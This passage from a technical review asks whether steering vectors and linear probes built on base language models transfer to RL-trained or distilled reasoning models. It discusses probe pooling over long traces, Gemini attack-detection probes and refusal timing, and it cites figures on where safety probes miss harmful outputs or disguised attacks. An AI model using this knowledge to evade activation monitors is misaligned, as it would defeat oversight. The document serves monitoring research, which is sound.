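The experiment also differs from reusing an existing steering vector. The base model supplied the activations, but the distilled model wrote the text and determined where backtracking occurred, so nobody could have made this vector before the distilled model existed. The experiment shows that the base model contained a usable direction, but finding that direction in advance would be harder.

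### Keeping a direction and using it

As with the invented models in the first section, whether steering works depends on the later layers as well as on the vector. Suppose a model backtracks whenever u·h exceeds some threshold, where h is the activation and u is the direction, of length 1, to which the later layers respond. Adding a vector v at strength α changes this quantity to

u·h + α(u·v)

If v also has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to u, then u·v = cos θ, so reaching the threshold takes 1/cos θ times the strength needed with a perfectly aligned vector. That factor is 1.35 at 42° and 5.8 at 80°. Tuning α can therefore make a vector work even if it points well away from u, as long as the larger α doesn't disrupt the model's other behaviour.

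A steering vector made on the base model can still work after reasoning training even if the corresponding direction has moved, as long as the vector has a large enough component along the direction the trained model now responds to.

Failure in the base model is just as hard to interpret. The later layers may not respond to the direction, which would make u·v close to zero. The threshold may also be too far away, the behaviour may need a second condition, or the researchers may have extracted a poor vector. The measure may also miss an effect. Ward and colleagues mostly counted two words, "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered a step without writing either would have scored zero.

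Steering vectors are often poorly extracted. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared vectors computed from activations with vectors optimised to produce the behaviour, using 9 behaviours and 18 models. The optimised vectors scored 0.68 on average, and the best computed ones scored 0.17. For answering in French or writing like a pirate, the computed vectors did no better than no steering, while the optimised ones had a clear effect. A computed vector's failure in a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the behaviour.

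### Steering nine base models towards their reasoning versions

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used optimised vectors to test whether a base model could match its reasoning version if the kind and timing of its reasoning steps were chosen for it. The paper studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were distilled from R1, and four came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, which was trained from Qwen2.5 base models with RLVR. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went through SFT and then RL.

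The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoders they chose had 5 to 15 features, with at most three active per sentence, so each feature came to represent a kind of reasoning step. A language model then named the categories from example sentences. The categories included "Step-by-Step Planning" and "Performing Calculations" in the ORZ models, and "Metacognitive Markers" and "Problem Restatement" in the distilled models. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs on average.

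The second step was to train a vector for each category. The researchers ran the reasoning model's answers through the base model and found the tokens where the base model would have written something else. At each of these positions, the autoencoder assigned a category c based on the reasoning model's activation. The base model's activation, at about 37% of the way through the network, then became

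h' = h + α(h, c) V_c

where V_c is the category's vector and α is a strength that a small neural network computes from h. Training adjusted the vectors and this small network, but none of the base model's weights, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token.

In the last step, both models predicted each next token from the text so far. If their predictions matched, the system used that token. If they differed, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's activation to select a category, and the base model generated the token with that category's vector added.

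In one example, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. The steered 32B base model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17. The unsteered model got it wrong.

The researchers measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed:

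recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If the base model scores 60%, the reasoning model 90% and the steered base model 75%, recovery is 50%. The table gives recovery on grade-school math (GSM8K), on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and on 1,000 other problems from the same source as MATH500. The last column is the average of the three.

| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems | Average |
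|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled 1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | −1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled 8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | −2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled 14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled 32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B (RL) | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B (RL) | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% |
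| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B (RL) | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B (RL) | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (SFT, then RL) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

The RL pairs recovered 76% on average. The distilled pairs recovered 8.5%, even though steering was applied to more of their tokens (12% to 24%, compared with 5% to 12% in the RL pairs). The paper's abstract gives 11% for SFT, which matches the table only if QwQ counts as a distilled model.

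Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly changes when a model uses reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation also adds new ones. This fits the crosscoder evidence that RL adds few new features.

The cleanest comparison is at 32B, where three reasoning models share one base model. On MATH500, the base model scored about 61% and the reasoning models between 96% and 98%. Steering raised the base model's score to 81.8% when it was paired with the RL model, but only to 66.4% with the distilled model and 66.3% with QwQ. The gaps between the base model and each reasoning model were almost the same size, so they don't explain the difference in recovery.

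The smaller pairs of models are less comparable. The paper assumes that RL-trained and distilled models of similar size perform about equally well, but on MATH500 the distilled 1.5B model scored 93.4% and ORZ-1.5B only 58.6%. Their base models also differ, since one had extra math training. ORZ-0.5B scored only 9 points higher than its base model on MATH500, so recovering 95% of that gap meant gaining about 9 points.

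Computed backtracking vectors failed to make the base model backtrack in the distilled 8B pair. Optimised vectors, which usually work better, also failed to bring out the reasoning model's ability in this pair. Poor extraction is therefore less likely to explain the earlier failure, although both studies steered at a single depth.

### What the reasoning model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in two RL pairs, ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, to find out which parts matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500.

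| Change to the method | Recovery, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Random category instead of the right one | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions instead of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

So the vectors, the choice of category and the timing all matter. The paper does not run these tests on the distilled pairs, where they could show which part of the method fails.

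The timing of the steering may convey more than which step usually comes next. The reasoning model reads the text at every token, and steering happens where it disagrees with the base model. If the base model is about to make an arithmetic mistake, the reasoning model may disagree at that point. Choosing among ten categories at 50 positions can convey up to about 166 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions carry too little information to give away answers. There is no sign that the vectors encode answers, and they weren't trained to, but some of the recovered accuracy could come from the reasoning model detecting the base model's errors.

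The prompts also differed. The reasoning models received an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models received only a plain question-and-answer format, so part of the gap may come from the prompt. Vectors that get a base model to work in steps could close that part without adding any reasoning skill. This would help the RL pairs more if the RL models' answers look more like ordinary worked solutions.

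The paper also cites the category vectors' lower training loss for RL models than for distilled ones. It describes this finding as independent of the first, but both come from the same vectors. We would also expect a lower loss if RL-trained models write text closer to the base model's own, as Huan and colleagues found when they compared next-token rankings.

### New skills, or a longer distance from the base?

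A fixed steering vector changes the activations in the same way wherever it is applied. This is enough if further training shifted the activations in much the same way on every token, but not if the shift depends heavily on the text. Distilled models usually differ more from their base models, so steering might fail on them for that reason, even if they had learned no new kinds of reasoning step.

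Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, provide the best evidence on this. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights using RL on math, science, code and instruction following. They then froze a copy of each starting model and trained one fixed vector per chosen layer to make the copy imitate the RL-trained version. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of RL's gain. When the vectors were trained to imitate models made without RL, performance dropped substantially and sometimes collapsed.

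However, the drop was larger when the teacher and student were further apart. Fixed vectors, LoRA and full training did about equally well when the two models' outputs were close, but when the outputs were far apart, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors. This suggests that distance explains at least part of the nine-pair result. The starting models had already been through distillation or other further training, so the result applies to additional RL rather than to the first stage of training after the base model.

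Another result weakens the claim that distillation needs large internal changes. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a 32B Qwen chat model with SFT on 1,000 reasoning traces from R1, allowing only a rank-1 change to each weight matrix. Such a change reads one direction and writes along another, so it resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. With 448 of these changes across all layers, the model recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Its MATH500 score rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning.

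Much of what SFT teaches can therefore also fit into a few directions, if each one acts selectively and at every layer. A handful of vectors at one layer could miss it. SFT could have created these directions, so the result doesn't show that the base model already had them. Using them as ordinary steering vectors required strengths more than 50 times the normal activation size and gave inconclusive results. The experiment also used only a thousand traces, far fewer than DeepSeek used for its distilled models.

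Behaviour also gives some support to the idea that RL teaches timing. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with versions trained further by RL and by SFT, on 80 problems with 100 attempts each. The RL version backtracked about as much overall as the starting model, but it did more of its backtracking on problems it could solve. The SFT version backtracked less everywhere, for example 10.4 times against 12.9 on correct attempts. This difference in behaviour doesn't show whether the internal directions stayed the same.

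### Training the vectors with RL

Researchers can also train steering vectors directly with RL. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights, added one trainable vector to the output of every layer, and trained only those vectors using RLVR on math problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that means training about 100,000 numbers instead of 7 billion.

The table shows average accuracy over six math benchmarks. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

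| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| RL on all weights, sampling | 43.8 | 26.4 |
| RL on a vector at every layer, sampling | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| RL on a vector at the best single layer, sampling | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| RL on a vector at the last layer, sampling | 29.4 | 14.7 |

Steering vectors at every layer recovered 97% of the gain from full RL in Qwen and 96% in Llama. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar result in six RL-trained image generators, where steering vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward.

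Part of that gain comes from RL making the models' choices less random rather than from better reasoning. Switching the original models to greedy decoding, with no training, produced about a third of the full gain in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. With greedy decoding throughout, the vectors still recovered 84% of full RL's gain in Qwen.

Some of the gain also comes from learning the answer format. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.6% to 78.9% with full RL and to 73.8% with vectors. But the same base model scored 51.9% in the nine-pair study, which used a different prompt and greedy decoding. The 0.6% score is probably so low because the model didn't present its answers in the form the checker required. Training the vectors fixes this,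 but that is a smaller improvement than learning to reason.

The earlier paper treats its results as evidence that RL amplifies skills the base model already has. This interpretation explicitly assumes that a steering vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones. The results don't test that assumption, and an optimised vector could push activations into a region the base model never normally reaches, where the later layers might behave in new ways.

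### What the trained vectors do at each layer

In their later paper, Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at one layer at a time to see how each one works. No later layer processes the last-layer vector, so it only raises the scores of certain tokens by a fixed amount. In Qwen, it made "To" more likely, mostly as the first word of the answer, as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no vector, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the vector made "Step" more likely as the first word.

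At the second-to-last layer, the vector acts mostly through the final feed-forward block. More than half of its benefit in Qwen remained when the researchers added it after the attention step, so it does little to change how the model moves information between tokens. It made words describing a process (such as "calculations" in place of "solution"), line breaks and Python comment markers more likely.

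Vectors in the middle of the network gave the largest gains, but how they work is less clear. The shift caused by an early vector does not seem to become the vector RL would have learned at later layers. In Qwen, the shift caused by the layer-10 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the trained vector one layer later, 0.24 four layers later and 0.09 nine layers later. Vectors at different layers improve accuracy by a similar amount but point in largely unrelated directions.

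Even within one layer, more than one vector can work. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in sequence on a distilled 1.5B model, with each set orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On science questions, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. In a similar test at two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that each additional orthogonal vector did worse. Performance fell at different rates in the two tests, but in both, a vector's success doesn't show that it is the one direction RL changed.

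### Moving trained vectors to a successor

Sinii and colleagues ran the most direct test of reuse. They used RL to train steering vectors on a base model, then added them unchanged to the chat and math versions of that model. For comparison, they also trained vectors on each of those versions.

| Successor | Without vectors | With the base model's vectors | With its own vectors | Share of own vectors' gain |
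|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B math | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat, chat prompt format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −1% |

The base model's vectors helped in five of the six cases. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, they achieved 55% of the gain from that model's own vectors, but this percentage can mislead because the model had little to gain, and the improvement was only 1.7 points. The math versions had much more to gain, and there the base model's vectors achieved about a third of the gain from the models' own vectors.

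The two Llama rows test the same chat model with different prompt formats. In the base model's plain-text format, the chat model did badly without vectors, and the base model's vectors helped a lot. In a format with the chat model's special tokens, the same vectors did nothing, although vectors trained on the chat model more than doubled its accuracy. The base model's vectors may have mainly helped the chat model handle the plain format. Since people use chat models with the models' own templates, the last row better indicates whether the vectors would be useful in practice.

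These successors were trained for chat or math, not with RL for long reasoning. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that base-model vectors might still work after a small RL update, because the successor's outputs stay close to those of its starting model. A researcher could test this by trying the same base-model vectors on an RL-only successor and a distilled one, each in its usual prompt format.

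## Can a probe fitted on short text read a long chain of thought?

A probe fitted on short text can often read a long chain of thought, as long as the operator changes the method for combining scores across tokens. The evidence comes from probes fitted on the reasoning model itself or on the model it started from just before RL. No published study seems to have fitted a probe on a pretrained base model and then run it on the reasoning of an RL-trained successor.

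The transfer tests on distilled and chat models used prompts of a sentence or two, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

### Two changes at once

When researchers apply a base model's probe to the output of a reasoning model trained from that base model, the weights are different and the text is long reasoning instead of short prompts. If the probe's AUC is 0.93 on the base model's short prompts and 0.76 on the reasoning model's output, either change could explain the drop.

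To separate them, a researcher can save the successor's reasoning and feed the same tokens to both models, since a language model computes activations for any text, even text it didn't write. Running the base model's probe on both models' activations for both kinds of text gives four results. The table shows invented AUCs for three possible outcomes.

| Cause of the loss | Base model, short prompts | Successor, short prompts | Base model, reasoning traces | Successor, reasoning traces |
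|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The weights | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Only the combination | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

If the text causes the loss, a better way of combining scores might help, but refitting the probe on the successor's short prompts won't. If the weights cause it, a new probe or a map between the two models' activations should help. The last outcome is the easiest to miss because the probe passes every test on short prompts.

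Each of the four conditions also needs a newly fitted probe for comparison, since long reasoning may be harder for any probe to read. The label must also mean the same thing in all four. "This request is harmful" and "the model's answer will be harmful" are different concepts, so a probe for one may do badly on the other even if it transfers well from short text to long reasoning.

Feeding the successor's reasoning to the base model works best for concepts that are properties of the text. If the concept is a property of the successor, such as whether it has already settled on an answer, the base model's activations can reflect only what can be inferred from the text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for training with a probe's score as the reward, where the probe can read either the current model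 or a frozen copy of the starting one.

Two studies have fed an RL-trained model's reasoning to its base model, but they compared predictions instead of running probes. *RAST* (2025) measured how often the base model's most likely next token matched the one the RL model had written, and reports that RL changes the probabilities of only a small set of key tokens. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) fed in the reasoning token by token and recorded where the base model would have chosen a different token. If most of what RL-trained models write is also likely under their base models, a base-model probe may work better on their reasoning than on a distilled model's, which imitates the output of a different model.

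### Turning thousands of scores into one

A linear probe scores each token, and pooling turns these scores into one decision about the whole text. Many probes for short prompts use only the last token or the last few. On a 10,000-token chain of thought, the choice of pooling can determine whether the probe works at all.

One option is to flag the text if any token scores above a threshold. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in harmless text do so, independently of one another. The chance of a false alarm on a harmless text of n tokens is then

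1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 9.5% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, which lowers these figures. If the scores moved together in blocks of 20, a 10,000-token trace would behave like 500 independent tokens, and the false alarm rate would still be 39%.

Averaging all the scores has the opposite problem. A harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up half of a 100-token prompt but only 0.5% of a 10,000-token trace. If the probe scores each token in the passage 2 points higher than the other tokens, the passage raises the average by 1 in the prompt and by 0.01 in the trace. The average scores of harmless traces on different topics probably differ by more than that.

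A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. To compare the three rules, suppose that scores on harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores in a 50-token harmful passage are 2 higher on average. For each rule, the table gives the threshold that keeps false alarms at about 1% on a 10,000-token trace, and the chance of flagging a trace that contains the passage.

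| Rule | Threshold | Chance of flagging the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.023 | 9% |
| Highest single token | 4.75 | 15% |
| Highest average of 10 consecutive tokens | 1.5 | Nearly 100% |

The single-token threshold has to be so high that only one harmless token in a million exceeds it, so tokens in the harmful passage, which average 2, rarely reach it. Averaging ten tokens reduces the random spread from 1 to 0.32, so the threshold can drop to 1.5 while windows inside the passage still average 2. The calculation favors the overall average because it assumes that all harmless traces have the same typical score.

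Attention probes learn which tokens to weigh more heavily. In a simple version, the score is

Σ exp(q·x_t) (v·x_t) / Σ exp(q·x_t)

where x_t is the activation at token t, the vector q picks out relevant tokens and v reads the concept from them. This can also fail on long text. Suppose q·x_t is 5 higher on a relevant token than on an ordinary one, so that the relevant token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight. Five relevant tokens then carry 89% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, 7% in a 10,000-token trace and 0.07% in a million-token one.

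### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used no very long prompts to fit the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash or to choose the thresholds. They tested the probes on prompts that combined a harmless or harmful request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

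| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest token for each head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, fitted on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

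As the arithmetic predicts, averaging scores over all tokens misses the attacks, taking the highest token score flags harmless prompts, and using short windows avoids most of both errors. The moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average. If scores are independent, this smooths them only about as much as averaging three tokens, which may be why stray tokens still trigger false alarms.

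Fitting an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as using windows but cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. Changing the pooling did nearly as well, which is encouraging for someone who already has a probe fitted on short text.

The probe with 10-token windows also missed 42% of short attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, so length was not the only difficulty. In the long prompts, the code around the request had little to do with the attack. A reasoning model keeps returning to the request as it works, so the signal may be less diluted in a reasoning trace.

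### Short labelled examples against the model's own reasoning

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the text in seven reasoning models, keeping each model's weights fixed. They wanted to use a model's activations on the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be harmful.

They fitted some probes on labelled examples from existing datasets, which they put into a fixed template that asked the model whether the concept was present. These examples contained none of the model's reasoning. They fitted other probes on the model's own reasoning, labelled by whether the answer that followed was harmful. The table averages the AUCs over the seven models.

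| Pooling | Fitted on templated examples | Fitted on the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.705 | 0.855 |
| Average | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| Maximum | 0.921 | 0.960 |

Probes fitted without reasoning traces did nearly as well with pooling as those fitted on traces, but much worse with the last token alone. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result depended heavily on which token was scored.

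The averages hide a difference between model families. With maximum pooling, the templated probes lost only about 0.01 AUC on the five Llama and Qwen models, but 0.10 and 0.12 on Google's two Gemma models. With average pooling, the templated probe was slightly ahead on one Gemma model and 0.02 behind on the other. So the best pooling rule for one model may not be the best for its successor.

Taking the maximum here is also less aggressive than flagging on any single high score. The probe first transforms each activation with a small neural network, then takes the highest value so far in each dimension, and then computes a score. A linear probe fitted on a base model would not include this processing unless someone added it.

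Some of the probes' success probably comes from the prompt, which they also read. A harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely, so a probe could do well without learning much from the reasoning. Harmful answers that follow safe-looking reasoning are a harder test, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their probes caught only about 40% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Predicting the answer partway through the reasoning

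Researchers have also used probes to study when a reasoning model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted attention probes to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes used activations up to a random point in the model's reasoning to predict which of four options it would eventually choose. They trained the probes on MMLU, which has mostly factual questions, and tested them on other MMLU questions and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

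They compared the probe with two other methods. In one, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. In the other, a second language model read the reasoning so far and predicted which answer the first model would give.

On MMLU, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the second model could predict it from the text. In one example, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90%. On GPQA, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, and for R1 it rose at about the same rate as the second model's. The model seems to need its reasoning on hard questions, but on easy ones it often seems to continue reasoning after its answer is settled.

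Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the probe for R1 was 88.0% accurate on MMLU. An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, reached only 31.9%, little better than the 28.2% of an attention probe fitted on random labels. This is discouraging for reusing old probes on reasoning, because most probes made on base models are of this kind. But MMLU is unusually hard for them, because a model may represent its choice among four options only at certain tokens. The harmfulness of a request could be readable at many more.

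On GPQA, the MMLU probes were 67.8% accurate for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing. The drop could mean that the probes transferred poorly to a new kind of question, or that on harder questions the models hadn't yet chosen an answer early in their reasoning for the probes to detect.

Boppana and colleagues trained the probes further on about 20 GPQA questions, but accuracy barely changed, at 67.8% and 51.0%. This is weak evidence about whether the original probes were already good enough, because the further training used a learning rate of 0.00001. In an earlier test on MMLU, probes trained from scratch at that rate stayed at chance after 20 passes through a much larger dataset.

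The thresholds also transferred unevenly. R1's probe confidence matched its accuracy fairly well on both sets of questions, but GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA. On MMLU, stopping R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

All of these probes were fitted on the reasoning models themselves, so the study can't show whether a base model's probe would have worked. Four of the models were Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and their probes had average accuracies from 55.4% for the 1.5B model to 73.4% for the 32B model. The smaller models may know fewer answers before they start to reason, which would make their choices harder to predict early.

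Other probes predict whether the answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested one on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the text. Only 45 of the attempts were wrong, so the gain of 0.243 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.129 to 0.365. A stronger text-based predictor did about as well as the probe when comparing answers to different questions.

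*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that linear probes could read correctness throughout a reasoning trace, but that steering along the same directions didn't consistently improve the reasoning. Even vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely didn't consistently improve the reasoning.

### Where in the reasoning does a model decide to refuse?

A chat model starts its reply right after the prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt reads the model at about the point where refusal is determined. In a reasoning model, that point can come later. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in three distilled models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with SFT and RL, including training to reason about safety rules.

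The dataset contains 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, every model wrote five reasoning traces, then five answers from each trace. An automatic grader scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 1.

If one trace always led to refusal and another always led to full compliance, the scores would vary a lot across all answers to the request but not among answers that followed the same trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues found roughly this pattern for some requests in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread among answers from the same trace was only 0.003, so its reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused.

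To find where in the trace the model decided, they chose the 32 requests per model for which the reasoning mattered most. They cut each trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each point. If all ten completions agree, the model has probably decided by that point.

In the distilled Llama-8B model, outcomes mostly settled early, often after the first sentence. When two opening sentences had nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from the same teacher, which suggests that both models learned the association between openings and outcomes from the teacher's text. In GPT-OSS-20B, outcomes settled gradually during the reasoning.

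The comparison involves one model of each kind, which is not enough to conclude that distillation produces early decisions and RL late ones. The two models also differ in architecture, and GPT-OSS-20B had dedicated safety training, while DeepSeek documents none for its distilled models. The 32 requests were also unusual, because the researchers picked those on which the models wavered.

The result means the best place to apply a probe depends on the model. A probe at the end of the prompt can still detect a harmful request, but that position may be too early to detect the decision to refuse. A probe at one fixed point early in the reasoning might work for the distilled Llama model but fail for GPT-OSS-20B.

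Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, as the difference in mean activations between requests the model refused and requests it answered. They averaged the activations over the last tokens of the prompt or over the whole reasoning trace. In chat models, a single direction of this kind accounts for refusal quite well. In the reasoning models, intervening on it affected refusal less reliably and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, so the direction seems to be mixed up with the model's other abilities. Averaging over a whole trace could contribute to this, because it combines sentences from before and after the model decides whether to refuse.

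### Probes from before RL on text from after it

Two RL experiments show how much the change in weights matters when the text is long, though neither began with a pretrained base model.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained reasoning models to stop once they had reached the answer. They started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and fitted a probe to detect steps written after the model could already answer correctly. To label the steps, they interrupted the reasoning at each one and had the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct answer as unnecessary.

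During RL, the probe scored each new piece of reasoning using activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, and answers with a high score received no reward. On coding problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of solutions from a model trained with ordinary GRPO and 7.6% from a model trained with this filter.

Parekh and Goyal then fitted a new probe on the trained model's own activations, which gave 29.0% and 6.9%, so the frozen and trained models led to nearly the same conclusion about the same kind of text. However, the two probes could flag different solutions and still have similar averages, and the study doesn't report how the old probe performed on the trained model's activations.

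They also tested the old probe against new labels for the trained models' solutions, again using the frozen copy. It ranked the solutions perfectly (AUC 1.000) before, during and after training. It had scored 0.928 on held-out data before RL, so the later examples were probably easier to tell apart.

Using a frozen copy this way avoids the change in weights, because the probe always reads the model it was made for. It requires one extra pass through a second model, which took about 319 milliseconds on a coding solution, compared with about 533 for a training step on a solution of similar length. But the frozen copy can only reveal what is in the text, which seriously limits its use for detecting things the trained model doesn't write down.

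Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did run old probes on the trained model's activations. They started from Google's Gemma-3-12B chat model and fitted some probes to find false factual claims in its long answers, and others to judge whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn such a claim. The judging probes supplied the reward for 360 steps of RL, and were again run on a frozen copy of the starting model.

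After training, Prasad and colleagues had the model write 32 corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick the best, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen corrections fixed or withdrew essentially the same share of false claims in both cases, so an operator wouldn't need to keep the frozen copy running.

That is good evidence that the probes still ranked corrections properly, but RL may not have changed the model much. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed almost the same, and without any corrections the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims. Picking the best of 32 also doesn't require the threshold to be right.

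The probe for false claims did need a threshold. It had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out answers from the starting model. On the trained model, with an unadjusted threshold, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. We can't tell whether RL made detection worse, because there are no matching figures for the starting model and the test also relied on another probe to locate the claims.

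Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles give the clearest evidence that a probe's threshold can fail after RL. In the ten runs that ended in false answers, the probe fitted before RL kept an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had shifted so far that the original threshold misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals. In runs that ended with an honest model, the same threshold gave 91% to 99.6% accuracy. The probe read a single token on short, artificial puzzles.

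A much smaller shift in scores would cause trouble on long text. The earlier rule flags a text if any token's score exceeds the threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token. If RL raises every score by half the spread of the harmless scores, the rate per token rises to 0.48%, and the false alarm rate over 100 tokens rises from 9.5% to 38%. The operator can reset the threshold using harmless examples alone, but these should include long reasoning by the successor, because short prompts wouldn't show how often its longer texts set off the probe.

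## Will base-model tools keep working as RL training grows?

Probes and steering vectors from the base model will probably keep working for a while, but researchers have tested the probes only after RL runs of a few hundred steps, and developers now train for thousands. In the longest public runs, the share of changed weights keeps growing slowly, and nobody seems to have tracked a concept direction through one of them. Long runs also tend to include stages of SFT, which may harm a base-model probe more than the extra RL does.

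### Changed weights over longer runs

Mukherjee and colleagues tracked a PRIME run in which the share of unchanged weights fell slowly and then began to level off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many as the PRIME run, and 86.0% of its weights stayed the same. They conjecture that the length of training matters mostly early in a run. They also consider whether all these models are badly undertrained and their updates would stop being sparse with much more RL, but think this less likely.

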